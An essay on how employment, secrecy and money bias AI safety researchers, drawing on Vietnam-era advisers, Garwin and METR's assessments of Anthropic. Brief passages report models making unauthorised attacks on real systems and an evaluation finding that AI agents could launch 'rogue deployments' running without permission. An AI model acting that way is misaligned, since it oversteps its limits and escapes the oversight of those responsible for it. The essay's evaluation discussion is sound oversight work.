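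Carlsmith doubted that written terms would be enough. He expected some friction, and he noted that social pressure can distort what people say even when the rules allow them to say it. He would also be busy, and he would know things he had to keep confidential. Readers would treat his views differently because of his employer, which might put him off writing about a subject at all. He said he would take it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted.

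This sort of pressure can work without threats. An employee might tell the communications team that she is writing about a rival's safety record, hear from a colleague that the timing is awkward, and decide to wait a month. By then the subject may be less topical and she may have moved on to something else, even though the company hasn't censored her.

### The effectiveness trap

James C. Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as the United States deepened its involvement in Vietnam. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he asked what had happened to the officials who doubted the war. Many had stayed in government and said little, which he explained by what he called the effectiveness trap. An official's most important asset is a reputation for being effective. Objecting too often can damage that reputation, so he gives way on today's issue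 to keep his influence for a later one. The same reasoning keeps him from resigning, because he might still prevent a few bad things if he stays.

The trap is hard to escape because the reasoning is sometimes correct. Suppose an adviser believes that objecting today has a 5% chance of changing a decision but would end her influence. If she expects that staying silent will give her a 20% chance of changing an equally important decision in three years, silence looks four times as good.

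But she has to keep her influence until then. If she has a 30% chance of losing it each year anyway, perhaps because the executive who trusts her leaves, she has about a 34% chance of still having it after three years. That reduces her 20% chance of success to about 7%. She also has to speak when the time comes, and unless she is at least 73% likely to do so, she should object today.

That may be optimistic, because in three years there will probably be another important decision ahead. If the same calculation keeps her silent again, her influence never does any good. If an argument for staying silent a little longer applies equally well every year, following it means staying silent permanently.

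Staying silent to preserve influence makes more sense when the situation is going to change. An adviser might let a misleading press release pass because she expects to help draft a far more important safety rule next month. She might be new to the job and gaining trust quickly, or know that the decision in front of her is already final. In each case she can say what she is waiting for and roughly when it will come. But she may be wrong to assume that she would lose all her influence by objecting, and she could test this by objecting to something small.

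People who expect AI to become extremely capable within a few years have less reason to stay quiet to preserve their influence, since there may be few later decisions to use it on. They can also expect their access to be unstable, given how quickly OpenAI's board changed in 2023. But a short timeline could be a reason to stay quiet for a while if one decision, such as whether to let AI systems run most of a company's research, were only months away and clearly more important than the rest.

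Carlsmith applies a version of the argument to whole companies. He thinks Anthropic's technical views on the risk of AI pursuing the wrong goals are unusually credible because the company leads the industry, and that it should "spend its 'crying danger' points wisely". A company that raised false alarms would find it harder to get attention for a real one. But if it never says in advance what would justify an alarm, outsiders can't tell whether it is staying quiet to protect its credibility or will always find a reason to wait.

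Thomson noticed that even rich and famous officials near the end of their careers kept silent to preserve their connection with power. If the purpose of silence had been to save influence for later, these officials should have been using theirs, because they had the most influence and the least time left to use it. This suggests that many of them valued the connection for its own sake.

An adviser can check herself for the same tendency. She could write down which decision she is waiting for and what she will do once it is made, and give this to a friend outside the institution. If she then finds a new reason to wait, the friend can ask her about it. She could also list the requests she has made that her superiors did not want to hear. A long record of small, welcome suggestions would show that people like having her around, but not that she could change a decision they cared about. Charbel-Raphael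 warns that a trusted adviser must eventually raise the largest risks or may become a sycophant, and she would find this warning easier to follow if she set a date for raising them.

Officials who did speak could be just as ineffective. Thomson described how his superiors made dissenters feel at home. When George Ball, an Under Secretary of State, began to express doubts about the war, they encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time, which let everyone feel they had given the case against the war a fair hearing, and the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he too had enjoyed the sense of acceptance when his boss called him his "favorite dove".

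The government also used doubters to calm critics, because it thought they were the best people to do it. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations about the war. Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. An AI company could similarly send its worried employees to conferences to show how seriously it takes the risks, while others decide what to build.

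Thomson's essay shows how the reasoning can go wrong, but not how often it does. He wrote from memory about one policy that went badly, and cases where patience worked would be harder to notice, because a war that an adviser quietly prevented would not have prompted such an article. He also allowed that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

Thomson thought American officials were especially reluctant to resign because, unlike British ministers, they had no seat in parliament to return to. AI safety researchers have an advantage over those officials because they can often resign, join a non-profit and keep working on the same problem, as Joe Benton did when he moved to METR. They would still lose access and perhaps money, but not necessarily their influence.

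### Ellsberg's warning

Access to secrets can also make a person worse at listening. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger of this in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to enter government and receive clearances higher than top secret. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints Ellsberg's account of the warning from his memoir.

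Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would first feel exhilarated, and then foolish for having written about these subjects for years without knowing the secret information existed. After about two weeks he would get used to having it and begin to think everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that secret reports were often wrong and left a great deal out. Until then, he would find it very hard to learn from people without clearances. He would keep wondering what they would advise if they knew the secrets, and eventually find this so tiring that he stopped listening. Since he would have to mislead them about what he knew, he would come to think mainly about what he wanted them to believe.

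Ellsberg said he had seen this happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself. The conversation comes from his own account, and *Who Will Tell the People?*, The Nation's review of his memoir, cautions that his understanding of his relations with other people is open to question. But the psychological claim doesn't depend on how well he remembered what he said to Kissinger. *Daniel Ellsberg on Secrets* (2015), a blog post by a former military intelligence officer, argues that the warning applies to any information that isn't public. It also mentions experiments on the "secrecy heuristic", the habit of finding a document more credible because it is secret.

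In an AI company, the secret might be an unreleased model that does things outsiders think are years away. An employee who has used it has good reason to ignore an outsider's claim that no model can do these things, but much less reason to ignore the same outsider on whether competition will push companies to cut corners, because she learns little about that from using the model. Working out which of a critic's claims the secret affects takes effort, and Ellsberg argued that people with access to secrets stop making that effort.

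Confidentiality makes this harder to correct. If the employee draws a bad conclusion from an internal result, an outsider who could have spotted the mistake never sees the result. The employee can discuss it with colleagues, but they have seen the same confidential information and may well have drawn the same conclusion.

### Selection, friendship and money

A company's staff can agree with each other even if working there has changed nobody's mind. Suppose a company hires 40 people who think it does more good than harm and five who doubt it. At first, about 89% of them approve of the company. If four of the doubters leave within two years, 98% of those who remain approve. The last doubter might reasonably wonder whether she has missed something, since all her colleagues disagree with her. But their agreement is weak evidence, because it mostly reflects who joined and who left.

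This also makes it hard to measure how much a job changes people. A survey that found AI company employees less worried than independent researchers could not show whether the job had reassured them or whether less worried people had applied. It would help to know what the same people thought before they joined. Carlsmith says he feels lucky to have published many of his main views before he joined Anthropic, and readers can compare them with what he writes later. He also planned to stay in touch with people who held different views, but he would not promise to keep his old opinions, since he might learn something at Anthropic that should change them.

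Friendships with staff can influence people who have never worked at a company. One commenter on an essay about working with company staff argued that the better you know people, the harder it is to believe they are doing something harmful. The commenter thought this was the most fundamental cause of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Someone replied that the effect may be weaker for outside safety researchers, because they mostly deal with the companies' own safety researchers, who are not generally doing anything bad. But the companies' safety researchers have to get along with the people who build the models, and could pass those people's views on to outsiders.

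A conflict of interest can bias what people believe as well as what they say. *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments modelled on the position of auditors, who are supposed to judge a company's accounts impartially. Being attached to one side in a deal biased participants' estimates of what a firm was worth, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Their private estimates were biased much like their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said publicly. The experiments were short and involved small sums, whereas an AI researcher may hold shares worth millions for several years. But she may also take more care over her judgement than a volunteer does.

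This fits the medical review described earlier, which concluded that conflicts of interest influence people subconsciously. Such influence is hard to detect by introspection. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he was willing to accept shares in Anthropic, another employee there replied that money had little effect on his own decisions. He couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares when he argued internally for something commercially costly. Another reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt him, but he thought other pressures on his judgement were much stronger, such as his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, his wish not to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of being in the know.

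Carlsmith agreed that the shares created a real conflict, because a decision in favour of safety could cost the people who made it a lot of money. But he wasn't willing to turn them down lightly. He could give some of the money away, and he also wanted security, more freedom in his later career and the ability to help his family. He decided to accept the shares for now, arrange his finances so he could comfortably leave, and reconsider as he learned more about the job.

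An employee who intends to donate all her shares to charity is still biased, because she wants them to be worth as much as possible and may find it easier to excuse a risky decision if she thinks the profits will save lives. Being able to afford to leave is more useful, because it lets her resign without hardship if she concludes that the company is doing harm, although it won't help her reach that conclusion.

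### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and rose to lead a team that built research infrastructure. He left in about August 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the company made the world better. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how his views changed over the next three months, during which he had hundreds of conversations with journalists, employees of other companies and people in AI safety.

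Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere and altruistic, and that this is part of the problem. Much of the company's justification for building the most capable models is that it can't trust anyone else to lead. Employees therefore have a reason to keep thinking badly of their competitors, especially Altman and OpenAI, because a more charitable view would make their own work harder to defend on safety grounds. People who have built their identities around doing good also find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful. Zarkesh writes that he was already questioning the company's effect on the world while he worked there, but "didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left".

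IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report on the letter, adds that Zarkesh used to call the company's culture a "hive mind" when he worked there. He could see that his colleagues thought alike, but he hadn't realised that their distrust might be turning important potential partners into enemies. He urges them to talk to people elsewhere in the industry, as he did.

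Zarkesh's account offers a way to test Karnofsky's view that too many of Anthropic's competitors don't take the risks seriously, a view that matters a great deal to the case for working at Anthropic. It could be true, but employees who need it to be true are badly placed to check it. If Zarkesh's theory is right, they would be slow to notice evidence that a rival was becoming more cautious. He complains that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave only one sentence to OpenAI's published measurements of how quickly its base models were improving, which Zarkesh considers an important disclosure.

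Zarkesh may have new biases. He gave up a job he was proud of, and it would be painful to conclude that he was wrong to leave. He also chose whom to talk to, and employees of rival companies had their own reasons to persuade him that Anthropic misjudged them. He recognises that OpenAI may have favoured its disclosure because a limit on AI progress based on those measurements would suit the company. The letter is good evidence that a thoughtful employee can miss his own motivated reasoning for nearly two years, but weaker evidence that his later opinion of OpenAI is correct.

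### The case for a well-informed audience

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research works outside the AI companies but spends much of his time trying to persuade their staff to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025), he calls people who do this moderates, and people who campaign for costly restrictions on AI development radicals. He agrees that moderates can become too friendly to the companies, but argues that their work gives them a large advantage in seeing the world accurately, because their audience knows the subject.

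Company researchers can tell when Shlegeris is bluffing, and they will think less of him for it. They attack the weak parts of his arguments, and he can look for evidence to answer their objections. He often changes his mind because they know things he doesn't. He can include proper caveats without worrying that they will make him less persuasive. Since he is trying to change particular practices, he has to learn how each company works, and he can see whether anyone does what he asked. He doesn't need to attract attention from strangers or form alliances with activists who share his demands for other reasons. He can also say provocative things privately to the people who need to hear them.

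Campaigners mostly address politicians, prominent people and the public, who know little about AI and have little time for it. Shlegeris thinks this encourages campaigners to sound confident and repeat slogans, and gives them little reason to get the details right. A campaigner may not find out whether a supporter who agrees with her in public will ever act. Shlegeris says many radicals seem to him disconnected from reality and careless in their thinking.

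He offers these as impressions from his own experience and says he hasn't settled on an overall view. He is excited about many radical projects and doesn't conclude that moderates have the better strategy. He thinks jobs at AI companies carry "substantial risks" to a person's judgement, and he isn't defending them. His argument is easy to misuse as a reason to take such a job, although employees do share some of the benefits of a well-informed audience.

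García Martínez's experience in Parliament partly supports him. Campaigners do get useful feedback, such as the complaint that led her to raise the next steps earlier in her briefings. She learned from this feedback how to present her case, but she could not have learned from it whether her case was correct.

Several commenters made strong objections. One pointed out that a moderate tests his ideas only against reality as company staff interpret it. They will challenge a false claim about how a model works, but probably not an assumption they share, such as that development will continue at roughly its present speed. As he gets better at persuading them, he may rely more on their assumptions and accept the limits they accept. This seems to be a drawback of the same incentive, since an informed audience that corrects the errors it sees also passes on the errors it doesn't notice.

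Another commenter said that nearly all of these advantages would be even greater for a physicist. It is easier to be accurate about which cheap safety measure a company could adopt than about how to change the way the world governs AI, but the harder question may matter more. Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt replied that the two groups share many questions, such as how quickly AI will progress and why it is dangerous. A moderate's better habits could help answer those.

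Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people who want to seem reasonable choose reasonable-sounding beliefs. His example was a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy whose median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was around 2050, a date he considered absurd in retrospect. Other commenters replied that the report had also given transformative AI about a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, so it disagreed with Yudkowsky less than he implied. One also distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies. If a person has alarming beliefs but makes modest requests, Yudkowsky's criticism applies to her only if the work gradually makes her beliefs modest too.

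The privacy that Shlegeris values also has a drawback. A commenter noted that if he says something provocative only to company staff, critics who might have shown the staff that he was wrong never hear it. Shlegeris accepted that moderates can't speak as freely about companies in public because they have relationships to protect. He said this harmed the field's collective judgement more than his own, since he could still speak bluntly in fairly large private groups. People outside those groups have to form a view of the companies without hearing what some of the best-informed people think of them.

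Some campaigners said that the description didn't fit them. A PauseAI volunteer with a machine learning background described a campaign about particular testing promises that the group said Google DeepMind had broken. The volunteer said the organisers had considered how the company's staff would feel, but agreed that it was hard to have a real two-way conversation with people at the frontier companies.

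Another commenter suggested that a PauseAI supporter could still seek out Anthropic's best-informed defenders, try to state their position in a way they would accept, and care whether they thought she understood the subject. She would get much of the correction Shlegeris values without having to ask for less than she wanted. This would require company staff to be willing to talk to her, and her to keep listening to people whose work she was trying to stop.

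## Combining or alternating the two roles

Company researchers who agree with a campaigner know more than she does but can say less publicly, and when she tests her arguments on them, she learns only what they are free to tell her. Some people have tried to have both access and a free public voice by keeping their position and speaking out anyway. Others work for an outside organisation that has access to the companies, or spend some years in one role and then move to the other.

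### Garwin and the supersonic transport

Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, advised American presidents in private for decades and sometimes opposed them in public. In 1970 he did both over the supersonic transport, a planned airliner funded by the government.

When Richard Nixon became President in January 1969, he ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport project, one by government officials and the other by a panel of outside experts led by Garwin, a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Primack and von Hippel (1974) report in *The Supersonic Transport* that Garwin's panel recommended ending the development contracts and withdrawing support from the prototype. The officials' working groups were also unfavourable, and one concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable. Nixon tried to keep both reviews confidential,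 and that September he announced that the project would go ahead.

Congressman Henry Reuss got the officials' review released within months, but Garwin's report stayed secret. Lee DuBridge, the President's science adviser, wrote in April 1970 that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that the report was highly critical of the programme. Primack and von Hippel think DuBridge meant to deceive Reuss.

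Congressional committees invited Garwin to testify after DuBridge mentioned Garwin's report in public. He told them that each time Boeing failed to meet the government's specification, the Federal Aviation Administration had issued a new one for a less desirable aircraft. He also said that an SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once. He then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited members of Congress who supported the project.

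*Remembering Richard Garwin* (Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel, 2025) quotes a 1970 interview in which Garwin explained how he reconciled this with his White House work. He said he was not a full-time member of the administration and compared himself to a lawyer with many clients, who may work for one after another as long as he doesn't use one client's information on behalf of the next. He kept the report confidential but didn't think he owed the President his silence about the aircraft.

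This worked because Garwin could make his case from facts that were not secret. Any expert could examine Boeing's troubles and the engine noise. If the strongest evidence against the SST had existed only in White House files, his rule would have kept him from using it, and he might have had little to say. An AI company employee who is worried by an unpublished test is usually in that position.

In December 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 41 against funding the SST, and both houses agreed to end it a few months later. Congress did this without seeing Garwin's report. The executive director of Friends of the Earth had sued for its release, and in April 1971 an appeals court held that the White House science office had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act. The office released the report that August, before the lower court could decide whether any of the Act's exemptions applied, according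 to Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971).

Garwin's testimony probably helped to defeat the aircraft, but many others also campaigned against it. Primack and von Hippel think the most effective scientist in the campaign was perhaps William Shurcliff, who had no insider access. Shurcliff worked from public information on evenings and weekends, sent press releases to some 200 newspapers and built a machine in his attic to address newsletters to about 4,000 supporters. Environmental groups lobbied Congress, and a weak economy made the project harder to pay for. Garwin's service in the White House had given him some of his expertise and drew more attention to his views, but Shurcliff managed without either advantage.

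*Advice and Dissent* (1974), by Primack and von Hippel, covers several disputes, including the one over the SST. They concluded that in every one, scientists' public activities influenced the outcome much more than confidential advice did. But they had chosen issues that grew into national debates, which would exclude any case where an adviser quietly talked an agency out of a bad idea.

### The end of the President's committee

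Nixon abolished PSAC in January 1973, immediately after his second inauguration. Frank von Hippel's obituary in Peace Magazine, *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* (2025), says this was "probably in significant part" because Garwin had publicly opposed the SST and the administration's missile defence programme. Von Hippel knows the history well, but he admired Garwin, who had supported him as a younger colleague. He also co-wrote *Advice and Dissent* and the 2025 remembrance, so all three accounts come largely from him.

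The timing fits his explanation only loosely. The committee lasted more than two years after Garwin's SST testimony, and he stayed on it until 1972, though he gave Congress further unwelcome testimony that year. Hans Bethe, George Kistiakowsky and other eminent former advisers had caused trouble too, by testifying against missile defence in 1969. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, recalled in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors* that Lyndon Johnson was already at odds with the scientists over space flight and the SST when he took office. In the same discussion, Kistiakowsky said that the committee had fought similar battles with the military in its first years, but entirely in private. Garwin's dissent was probably one of several causes, and it may have mattered mainly because it confirmed what Nixon already disliked about his scientists.

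To the extent that it was a cause, much of the harm fell on other people. The rest of the committee lost their access too, and von Hippel writes that a later council of presidential advisers never had the influence PSAC had in its early years. Garwin went on advising the government for most of his life. President Clinton appointed him to a joint panel with Russia on surplus plutonium. Under President Obama, he spent every other Friday at the White House science office, where the staff saved up questions that none of them could answer. He lost another post in a similar way when George W. Bush took office and his administration dismissed the whole arms control advisory board that Garwin chaired, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001).

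An AI company employee who is thinking of speaking out should consider her colleagues' access as well as her own, because managers might respond by showing the whole safety team less. But loyalty doesn't reliably preserve access either. DuBridge advised against the SST in March 1969. A year later he told a congressman, "I am a soldier", and said he would support the President's decision. Nixon replaced him that September.

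Garwin had protections that few advisers have. IBM paid his salary and had agreed that he could spend up to a third of his time advising the government. It also insisted that he not tell the company what he was working on or testifying about, so that nobody could blame it for his views. He made clear that he spoke as an individual. He was also so good at the technical work that officials kept wanting his help. In *The Advisor's Dilemma*, another chapter of their book, Primack and von Hippel found only two disputes among their cases in which government advisers had taken their concerns to the public, and Garwin was involved in both.

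Wiesner thought that part-time advisers should be free to dissent but full-time staff should not. If an official was unhappy enough with a programme to want to fight it, Wiesner said, "the proper thing to do is quit." The biologist Lederberg put more weight on confidentiality, arguing that a president needs advisers whose discretion he can trust, however deeply they disagree with him. A president who expects his advisers to testify against him may stop asking them difficult questions. But Garwin kept his advice confidential, and the White House still misdescribed his report. Primack and von Hippel would let an adviser keep ordinary confidences but have her speak out when a policy threatens public health and welfare, or when officials mislead the public about the evidence.

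One full-time official did testify against the SST and keep his post, at least for the moment. Russell Train chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, and in May 1970 he warned a congressional committee about airport noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. A senator's aide said this gave the "stamp of seriousness" to worries that people had dismissed as scare stories. Since Train's job was to look after the environment, it would have been hard to call his testimony disloyal. An AI company could write into an employee's contract that her job includes telling legislators about risks.

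### Company employees who speak out

Evan Hubinger publicly backed part of Coxon's resignation warning in September 2026 and stayed at Anthropic. He said that the company was not clearly on track to get a plan for controlling superintelligence. Under Wiesner's rule, a full-time employee like Hubinger should either support Anthropic or leave.

Perhaps the rule did not really apply, because Hubinger was not fighting the company, which he said was trying its best. His estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade was also not far outside ordinary opinion. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI, with extinction or a similarly severe result. Anthropic's own chief executive had signed a statement calling extinction risk a global priority, so punishing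 a senior scientist for saying the same thing in plainer words would have been awkward.

Losing Hubinger would also have hurt Anthropic. He led its work on alignment science and had worked on these problems for almost a decade, according to Benton. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was relying on its reputation for caution. Dismissing him that week would have brought Coxon's accusation renewed publicity and probably persuaded some of his colleagues to leave too.

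None of this would do much to protect a junior engineer on a work visa whose manager finds talk of extinction embarrassing. It might not protect Hubinger either if he said something different. He gave a general opinion about the future and revealed no test results. If he had written that a particular model failed a particular test and that executives decided to release it anyway, he could have breached his confidentiality obligations, and the company would have had a stronger motive to act against him and a better legal excuse.

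The AI company employees who signed the July letter on slowing automated AI development were safer because so many people signed. More than 1,300 eventually did, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Suppose a company is willing to lose at most ten researchers over a letter. It can dismiss every signatory if ten of its staff sign, but if 300 sign, each faces at most about a 3% chance of dismissal, and most companies would probably not dismiss anybody.

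The letter was also easy for employers to tolerate. Its signers wanted help slowing the whole industry, which would not put their own companies at a disadvantage. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for something similar in September.

But a letter can protect its signers only if many people can sign it. Hundreds of researchers can sign a statement that development is moving too fast, because they can all see that for themselves. If only five people saw a worrying test, nobody else could honestly vouch for it, and the company would know whom to blame. A joint letter therefore protects insiders much better when they make broad claims that outsiders could make anyway than when they make specific claims that only insiders can make.

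Primack and von Hippel wrote that it is usually ineffective for an insider to sign a petition or make one public statement and then go back to normal work, and that this will probably only antagonise the officials he advises. The actions of AI companies offer some evidence for and against this view. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps, partly in response to growing alarm among researchers, to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised attacks on real systems. But both were reportedly also working on more powerful models, and OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training one on 28 August.

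### What METR saw at Anthropic

An independent evaluator avoids some of these difficulties because the company provides the access but somebody else pays the salary. METR, the non-profit that Benton was about to join, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. Its longest stay at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Its evaluators held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

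METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

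The estimate depended a good deal on METR's analysis choices. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. The 1.4 might be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure of that too.

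METR found other evidence more useful than benchmarks, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of what METR considered most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely state its main conclusions, and it could say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings relied on it. It also published a table of the important items it could and could not discuss.

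Anthropic's reason deserves to be taken seriously, particularly by people who fear a race, because a detailed account of how one company doubled its pace would be useful to every other company that wanted to do the same. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Outside experts are most useful when evidence is ambiguous, but they could not see this evidence.

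Unlike Garwin, who gave Congress evidence it could check while a report stayed confidential, METR gave the public its conclusions while much of the evidence stayed secret. Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group", which gave most readers little basis for judging it beyond the word "independent".

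METR published a second document the same day, about the risk report Anthropic had issued in August. The public version of that report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR had also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

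The public sentence may well have been true, but it would have made Anthropic seem more certain than it was. Only someone who had seen both versions could point this out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. That reassurance is more credible than the company's own because METR had just shown that it was willing to disagree.

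### Depending on the next invitation

METR did all this with Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic could decide not to invite it back. That gives an evaluator a reason to soften what it writes. Suppose a blunt sentence creates a 10% chance that the evaluator will lose its next five assessments. The expected loss is half an assessment, which may seem too much for slightly clearer wording. If the evaluator reasons this way about every sentence, its report will be much gentler than its actual view, even though no single change seemed important. Similar reasoning led Thomson's officials into the effectiveness trap.

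Some evidence suggests that METR has resisted. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and wrote in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Three months later, Anthropic let METR in for eleven weeks. Amodei has also said that he welcomes criticism. In an October reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day".

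This shows that Anthropic tolerated harsh reviews, but it doesn't show that METR published every criticism it had, because outsiders can't see any it dropped. A chief executive's good humour is also less secure than a contract, since he might feel differently about a finding that could stop a product launch or lower the company's share price.

The limits on publication also seem to be tighter when the subject is more commercially important. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work, and judged that the redactions were on balance justified. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. The November assessment covered how Anthropic improves its models,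 which is what its rivals would most like to know and may also be what the public most needs to know, if the danger comes from AI that speeds up its own development.

Voluntary assessment can also punish openness. Anthropic gave METR the private version of its risk report and got headlines about what the public version had left out. A company that refused to take part would have avoided those headlines. Unless customers or governments treat a refusal as a bad sign, executives may conclude it is safer to keep evaluators out.

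Better terms could reduce these problems. A company could guarantee access for several years and promise not to end it because of anything the evaluator publishes. In the example above, the blunt sentence would then not put the evaluator's access at risk until the guarantee was close to expiring. A law requiring every frontier company to admit evaluators would go further, because a company could no longer avoid criticism by refusing them access.

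Publication rights are harder to settle, since some secrets are dangerous to publish. METR's right to say that important evidence is missing is a useful minimum. It lets readers discount the report appropriately, although it doesn't let them check it. A stronger arrangement would take the final decision about redactions away from the company. Primack and von Hippel proposed a similar arrangement for government secrets in *Toward an Open Advisory System*, in which Congress would create an independent board with the power to rule on what officials had classified. Nixon's rules forbade officials to classify information to conceal errors or prevent embarrassment, but an agency that wanted to hide an error was unlikely to rule against itself.

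An AI company could also agree that its redactions would expire after, say, a year. By then its rivals would probably have found most of the same methods. The evidence would be less useful to the public, but experts could still check whether the evaluator had interpreted it well, and use that to judge how far to trust the evaluator's next report.

Money is the easiest part to fix. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but the company gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Other companies also provide free access, and METR says it relies on this for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. This is a kind of financial stake, even though no cash changes hands. Donors could pay the ordinary price for this access, provided they don't have large investments in the companies.

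No set of terms will help if the evaluator doesn't know what to ask for. METR acknowledged after the 2025 review that its practices would not hold up against a company trying to game them. An evaluator that sees only what managers choose to show can judge whether their argument follows from their evidence, but it may never learn about any experiments they left out.

### Evaluators inside the building

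One way to combine the two roles is to embed evaluators in a company for weeks or months, with much the same access as staff. They can overhear a complaint, notice that a safety check is switched off or ask an engineer what a puzzling chart means. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how David Rein worked inside Anthropic as a red-teamer, looking for weaknesses as an attacker would. He found several that a misbehaving model could exploit. His work was part of an assessment of four companies, which concluded that their AI models could already start small "rogue deployments", in which AI agents run without permission and pursue their own goals.

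Rein's findings would have been very hard to make from outside, because the weaknesses were in systems the public never uses. Having evaluators present might also change how employees think. The writer who compared insiders with outsiders argues that staff who expect outsiders to scrutinise their claims will feel more pressure to believe things they can defend. This would help even if the evaluators published very little.

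The case against embedding an evaluator is that she gradually becomes an insider, with the friendships and shared assumptions that can bias any employee. As confidential information makes up more of what she knows, she needs the company's approval to say more of what she thinks. Primack and von Hippel describe a similar change in government advisers, who went through a long process of "socialization" in Washington until their self-esteem depended partly on their association with powerful people.

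Companies also have reasons to object. An evaluator who spends the autumn at Anthropic and the spring at OpenAI could unintentionally carry ideas from one to the other. A company that worries about this may show her little that matters, and it can still say that independent evaluators work in its offices.

These are reasons to limit how long any one person stays embedded, but not to stop embedding people. An evaluator could send different people each time and ask colleagues who have never worked at the company to question the draft. Those colleagues would need permission to read the confidential evidence, because without it they could judge the draft no better than other outsiders. If the embedded staff wrote down beforehand which results would alarm them, the colleagues could also check whether the staff's standards had changed.

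### Taking the roles in turn

Joe Benton has combined access and independence by moving from Anthropic to METR. He had planned to explain the move later, but Coxon's resignation made him publish on 11 September, two weeks after leaving. His main fear was that a company could lose control of its systems, or begin improving them explosively, without the public ever knowing. Most people who leave a company over such a fear lose their access immediately, but METR is one of the few organisations that could regain some of it.

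He also brought knowledge that METR could use. Someone who has worked on a company's safety team knows which records it keeps and which questions its managers find hard to answer. That could partly solve the problem of an evaluator seeing only what the company chooses to show it. But his past at Anthropic could also make people doubt his assessments of it, because they suspect he is loyal to old friends or wants to justify leaving. The writer on outsiders thinks that even a former connection to a company might disqualify someone from work that depends on neutrality. METR could have him assess other companies first and disclose any shares he still holds.

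A researcher can also begin in public and join a company later, as Carlsmith did. Readers can then compare her later views with her earlier ones, and an employer that knew her opinions when it hired her would look foolish if it later complained about them. A person who joins a company straight after university has no such record. If she thinks at 30 that the company is doing well, neither she nor anyone else can easily tell what she would have thought without the job.

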